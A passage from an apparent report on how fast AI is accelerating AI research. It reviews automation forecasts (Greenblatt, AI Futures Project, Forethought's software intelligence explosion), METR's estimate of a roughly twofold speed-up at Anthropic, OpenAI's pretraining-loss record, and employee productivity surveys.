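| Making some applications of AI more efficient | Yes |
| Building environments in which to train models | Unclear. It is fairly hard to tell whether an environment is sound |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear |
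| Optimising full-scale training runs | Mostly no. Checking takes expensive runs, and some changes alter the model's behaviour |
| Finding ideas, setting up experiments and interpreting results | Mostly no. These take taste, and often costly experiments too |

The first row is reimplementation inside a laboratory, with the slow version as the reference program. Evidence from gotree and Bun applies directly to the first two rows. The last two rows cover much of what researchers do, so Greenblatt concludes that very strong performance on the narrower group of tasks alone would bring a moderate speed-up, after which something else would quickly hold the company back.

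Even so, he nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had not expected AI to manage such large projects so soon, and he took this as a sign of greater general ability and more effective training. New models had also beaten his expectations twice in a few months, and he expected companies to train on much more computing power in 2026. He found that simple improvements in how agents were organised made a large difference, so models probably had abilities that ordinary use did not reveal.

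He also saw the time horizon on these tasks growing faster than exponentially. An agent that notices and repairs all its mistakes can work on a project of any length, so past some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. This is the hardest of his reasons to apply to research, because the agent notices its mistakes when a test fails, and the tasks in the last two rows of the table can't be tested easily. Growth may become faster than exponential on those tasks too, but success on the tasks in the first row isn't strong evidence of when.

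Greenblatt, an experienced forecaster, updated moderately when he moved from 15% to about 28%, and by less than the word "doubled" suggests. The change multiplied his odds by 2.2. In effect, he treated everything he had learned, from the C compiler to the new models, as a little over twice as likely in a world where full automation comes by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. The compiler was a large rebuild, but it accounted for only part of the update.

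His estimate also depends slightly on the definition. He gives 30% for a weaker milestone he calls parity, at which a company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps 26% for full automation, where losing them would slow progress by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031. He described these numbers as unstable, and they predate most of the year's developments. He also listed evidence on the other side: taste and judgement seemed to be improving considerably more slowly than agents' general abilities, and using expensive experiments as efficiently as a top researcher seemed at least several years away.

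### Long projects made of short tasks

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, offers another, independent explanation for AI's success on very long software projects. She points out that people rarely do a year of programming as one task. Ten people couldn't split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project divides more easily, and teams nearly always break a project of several years into parts. Cotra compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which nobody would call one very long problem.

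Suppose one project consists of 100 separate one-day jobs and another of 100 one-day experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Both would take one person 100 days, so METR's time-horizon measure counts both as 100-day tasks. A hundred workers could finish the first in a day but could not speed up the second. Gotree, with its many separate commands, is close to the first kind. If AI succeeds at such projects because each worker needs little context, its success shows that it can reliably do jobs of a day or so and keep track of many of them, but not that it could pursue one difficult line of thought for months.

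Cotra mentions a colleague's suggestion to measure a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this is close to the time one person would need, but the two measures diverge for longer tasks. Time horizons in the usual sense, which are based on one person's time, could then grow very quickly even if AI were not handling tasks that would take a large team any longer. The measure would also help to compare rebuilds with research. A large team could finish Greenblatt's software projects much faster than one person could, whereas it might not shorten the year a mathematician spends on one hard conjecture at all.

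Cotra doubts that the extreme version of the argument is right, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing six months of work so that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AI workers are cheap and will do tedious work, so a company could have them write far more documentation than people would tolerate. In early 2026 she put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of that year at about 10%, mainly because AI research judgement and creativity still lagged.

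Easily divided work, such as searching over settings, testing many variants and building 50 evaluation tools, still matters in research. But the argument does mean that forecasters should ask how much of a research programme has to happen in sequence, which neither *p* nor a time horizon measures.

### Coding and taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecasting model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), treats implementation and judgement, or "taste", as separate skills. It first estimates when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researcher's taste, which would make it a superhuman AI researcher and leave the company's human researchers with nothing to add. Coding speed determines how fast the company can implement experiments, and taste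 determines how much it learns from each one. Once coding is automated, further improvements in it matter less and less because computing power limits how many experiments the company can run.

The link between coding speed and research speed has had a large effect on the forecasts. When the project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because the new model gave partial automation less credit for speeding up research. That change affected the forecast more than all the new evidence about AI since the previous model. The forecasts soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

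The first version used METR's time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, but left open how long a horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made coding uplift the main measure instead. In a simplified version of its method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, the figure for new recruits in METR's second trial and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same method would give spring 2030.

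Bun's speed ratio of 33 is already above the target of 20, yet the automated coder has not arrived. The target covers all the coding at an AI company, including the parts where AI barely helps, while Bun's ratio comes from one job that suited AI unusually well. If AI did half of all coding 30 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, coding uplift would be 1.9, close to Kokotajlo's guess. Using a ratio from a rebuild as this model's value for uplift would be a serious mistake.

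Rebuilds can still inform other parts of the model. One of its parameters describes how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, in particular whether a few tasks remain long after AI can do most of them. Anthropic spent months comparing two versions of its Messages API, which is evidence that some tasks do remain. Repeating a rebuild with successive models would also show how fast AI is improving at it. Carlini did this informally with his compiler.

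None of this helps with taste, for which the evidence is thinner and conflicting. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research tasks with verifiable answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable may have done little better than chance. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers and not whether the proposals would have worked, but the two results fit the pattern of the previous section, where AI did much better when answers were easy to check.

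The latest forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, which was very unlikely so soon under their model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this milestone before 2029 at 50%. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. They warn that the modelling, which they published quickly, may contain errors.

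These forecasts depend on how fast AI's judgement improves where nobody can easily check it. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model that splits research taste into two skills. The first is knowing which gains from small experiments will survive at full scale, which a company can eventually measure. The second is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to measure. If both skills improve at the same rate, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If the second improves a sixth as fast, which is an assumption and not a measurement, that AI arrives 20 months later, in February 2029. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reasons from AI's progress on verifiable problems that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

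Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the forecasts, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that soon excels at everything else. Companies may lack data from other fields, so neither reimplementations nor evidence that AI speeds up AI research can show whether that step would follow.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adapts the same model with fewer parts and deliberately conservative assumptions, and gives a later date, with more than 99% of AI research automated in late 2032. It dates from February, before most of the year's evidence. Related models differ by five years, which suggests that the choice of model structure still matters at least as much as any one measurement.

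### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after AI has gone from speeding up coding to automating research. They assume that AI has replaced each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold computing power constant. Better software then supplies more AI labour, which improves the software again. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments (σ) to 1, so there is no hard ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research.

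The median guess is that software progress would at first be 8 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. Thirty copies working at 30 times the speed supply 900 times the labour, so the speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labour. If the pace of progress rises as a power of labour, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.31. With that exponent, doubling the pace takes nearly ten times the labour, so a company that expected ten times the labour to produce ten times the progress would overestimate the speed-up by a factor of about five.

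Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power, which further reduces the overall speedup. If software progresses at 8 times its old pace, overall progress is 4 times as fast as before if computing power stops growing, or 4.5 times as fast if it keeps growing at its old rate.

The later pace of progress depends on *r*, their measure of the returns to software research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, and with the exponent of 0.31, each doubling takes about 3.5% less time than the one before. Over the whole range, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope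 calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. After METR's November report, Davidson considered sustained acceleration more likely than before but thought it "could still go either way".

Rebuilds are of limited use in this model. They can show workers getting in one another's way, which causes part of the waste. Carlini's agents lost time this way on the Linux kernel until he found a better way to divide the work. But a rebuild can't help estimate *r*, which depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. An existing program has a fixed set of features to copy, and the last need not be much harder than the first. The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the evidence needed to estimate *r*. The gain from each record shrank over time, but calculating *r* would also require knowing how much work went into each record.

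## Measured acceleration of AI research

The forecasts in the previous section depended on assumptions about how much of research is implementation and how far labour can replace computing power. Measuring how fast AI models improve avoids both assumptions. Improving a model takes discovery, implementation, checking and computing power, so the pace of improvement already reflects whichever of these limits it most. Anthropic's model translated Bun 33 times as fast as people. If it also made research 33 times as fast, Anthropic would now make as much progress each year as it used to make in decades. The best public estimate is that it now makes about as much progress each year as it used to make in two.

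### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent August 12 to October 29 at the company. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the team also saw forecasts for a future model and measurements from the main stages of training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

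The published part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

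The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, mainly because a capability index has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmark tasks are much harder than the mid-level ones, solving a few more of them is a large advance, and recent progress looks fast. If they are only slightly harder, the same results show much less acceleration. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the pace barely changed or nearly tripled.

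The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The public models alone could also fit a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. One unusually large model could produce such a jump without any help from AI in the research. A jump alone no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. That would put the lasting acceleration somewhat below METR's main figure.

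Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They relied on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

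There is some reason to trust the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had separately reached a similar figure. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be, because both organisations used Anthropic's data.

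The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and AI has improved less on open-ended work. A doubled pace on AECI may therefore overstate how much faster AI is improving at the judgement that research needs. Saturation has the opposite effect, because a model that already solves nearly every task in a benchmark can't score much higher even if it improves.

### Separating AI's share from chips and staff

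A company can also progress faster by hiring people or buying chips. METR checked the training compute records and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that it was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the change came from AI. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the reasons for this attribution are redacted.

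If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Research acceleration is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for training the final model, and when AI lets them produce more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test the ideas on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

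(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company multiplies research compute by *K* to match, progress also goes *K* times as fast, but on a logarithmic scale only 55% of the gain comes from labour. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI itself and lowers research acceleration from 1.7 to about 1.3.

This adjustment is probably too large, because chips are scarce and Anthropic could hardly have expanded its research compute as fast as AI expanded its labour. The two shares are also useful for different purposes. Without its AI tools, Anthropic would have less reason to spend so much on experiments, so it makes sense to count the extra chips as an effect of AI. The lower share is more relevant to a government considering a limit on research compute, a policy Tadepalli favours.

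A more serious challenge comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models such as o1. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI does find an earlier acceleration of this size. The best score on its index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before.

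METR also doubts that AI caused most of the change in late 2025, so its view is closer to this one than it first appears. The two views differ on what has kept the pace up since then. A single improvement in training would put the scores on a steeper straight line. Growing help from AI could also produce a straight line if it only offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, though without that difficulty it would make the scores curve upwards. A year of scores from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the evidence that persuaded METR is not public.

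### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Companies first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then improve it with methods such as reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is the average of

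−log(probability).

Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale. It is e raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing at random between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and by about 14% a year after it.

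The ratio is so large partly because the old slope was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. In that period OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training. If the loss had fallen by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, OpenAI's same progress in 2026 would be 3.5 times the old pace instead of seven times.

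gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without any help from AI. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large model had used. When the company solved its problems, in about March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then train on computing power it had not yet used for this purpose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation fits both the flat stretch and the timing of the break, so the loss record by itself is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research.

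Measurement error is a less likely explanation, though Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which affects the loss. That change could distort the earlier slope but would not cause a break in early 2026.

Even a true sevenfold change in the loss would not mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss record.

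Two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (the text a model writes while working on a problem), according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model that predicts text better might gain less than expected on tasks that reward long reasoning.

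### What employees say about their own speed

Employees report much larger gains than either company's models show. According to wunan, a commenter who doubted the figures, an earlier Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a new model) gave a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026, 130 members of the company's research teams gave a median estimate of about 4x for their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the average at about 12x. METR's list of earlier surveys includes none from OpenAI or Google.

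Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes a fourfold productivity gain to mean that AI is as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and he considers that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence. METR also treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

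People can be right about how much faster AI makes them and still overestimate how much value it adds. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question's wording. The gap is probably because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher can now build an elaborate dashboard in an hour, even though the project may hardly need it.

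In a larger example, from inside Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the job took Claude the whole month, its speed ratio was 48, in the same range as the ratios from rebuilds. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so it didn't save anyone four years. The fixes were useful, but the ratio doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrived.

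Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated researchers' uplift from their output instead of their opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took a share *β* of their time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^*β*, or 2.8 if *β* is one-half. The result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, because the amount of code people choose to write already reflects how useful more of it is. The result depends much more on *β*, with an uplift of 2.3 if *β* is 0.4 and 5.3 if it is 0.8.

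Lines of code are a poor measure, as Anthropic also says. Kwa takes from METR's first trial a rough figure that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is right, the eightfold increase in lines shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimated uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, well below what employees reported in the same period.

Anthropic attributes the gap between individual productivity and progress to the kind of work that AI speeds up. In April it said its progress was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling and that the gains were in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In June it said people still had an advantage in choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It added that most progress is incremental and that AI already does much of that work well. By November the company had told investors that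 it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it has already met that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI has said less about individual productivity. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms is possible as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

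### Between the rebuild ratios and the measured pace

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to the uplift that would produce it. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently its software uses that power. If each used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a software speedup of 2 to 3 times. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed today to about 10 times.

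That is close to the 12 from Anthropic's polls, though Cotra says a figure well above or below 10 is plausible. Kwa's calculation gives a much smaller uplift. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of only 3.5. Much of the difference arises because Kwa applies the exponent to research as a whole, while Cotra applies a similar one only to software progress and also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The table shows how the speed-up in Bun's rebuild translates into the pace of research under each set of assumptions.

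| What the figure compares | With Cotra's uplift, autumn 2026 | With Kwa's uplift, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's translation with its original development | 170 | 170 |
| Bun's translation with the same job done by hand | 33 | 33 |
| Researchers with AI and without it | 10 | 2.8 |
| AI progress now and before | 2 | 1.8 |

Counting only the work that the AI repeated reduces the ratio by a factor of about five, on either set of assumptions. Inherited decisions therefore explain a good part of the gap between the uncorrected ratio of 170 and the measured acceleration of 2, but the like-for-like ratio of 33 is still about 16 times the measured pace. Even with a perfect correction for the decisions inherited from the first builders, the speed of a rebuild would be a very poor predictor of research speed.

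The next step, from 33 to the researchers' uplift, is a reduction by a factor of about 3 with Cotra's figure and 12 with Kwa's. It reflects how much of the researchers' work suits AI less well than a translation with over a million checks. That work is harder to check and needs more new ideas, and the available data do not separate the two effects. An experiment that Anthropic published in April shows how a gain can shrink in practical use. Two researchers spent a week studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

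Computing power and harder ideas account for the last step, a factor of 5 for Cotra and 1.6 for Kwa. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now run far more. Those extra experiments all need chips. If Cotra is right, many more chips would greatly speed up research, whereas Kwa's figures imply that AI able to do more of a researcher's job would help more than extra chips.

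A delay may also explain some of the gap. A model that employees first used in October came from months of earlier work, much of it done with weaker AI. If staff really went from 4 times their unaided output in March to 12 times in October, the October models mostly reflect the lower figure. Kwa's estimate for the spring, 1.8, is also close to the pace METR measured in the autumn. That fits a delay of about half a year, but it could easily be a coincidence. A delay would mean that progress keeps accelerating for a while even if the tools stop improving. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If a shortage of chips explains the gap instead, better tools should raise staff uplift much more than the pace of new models.
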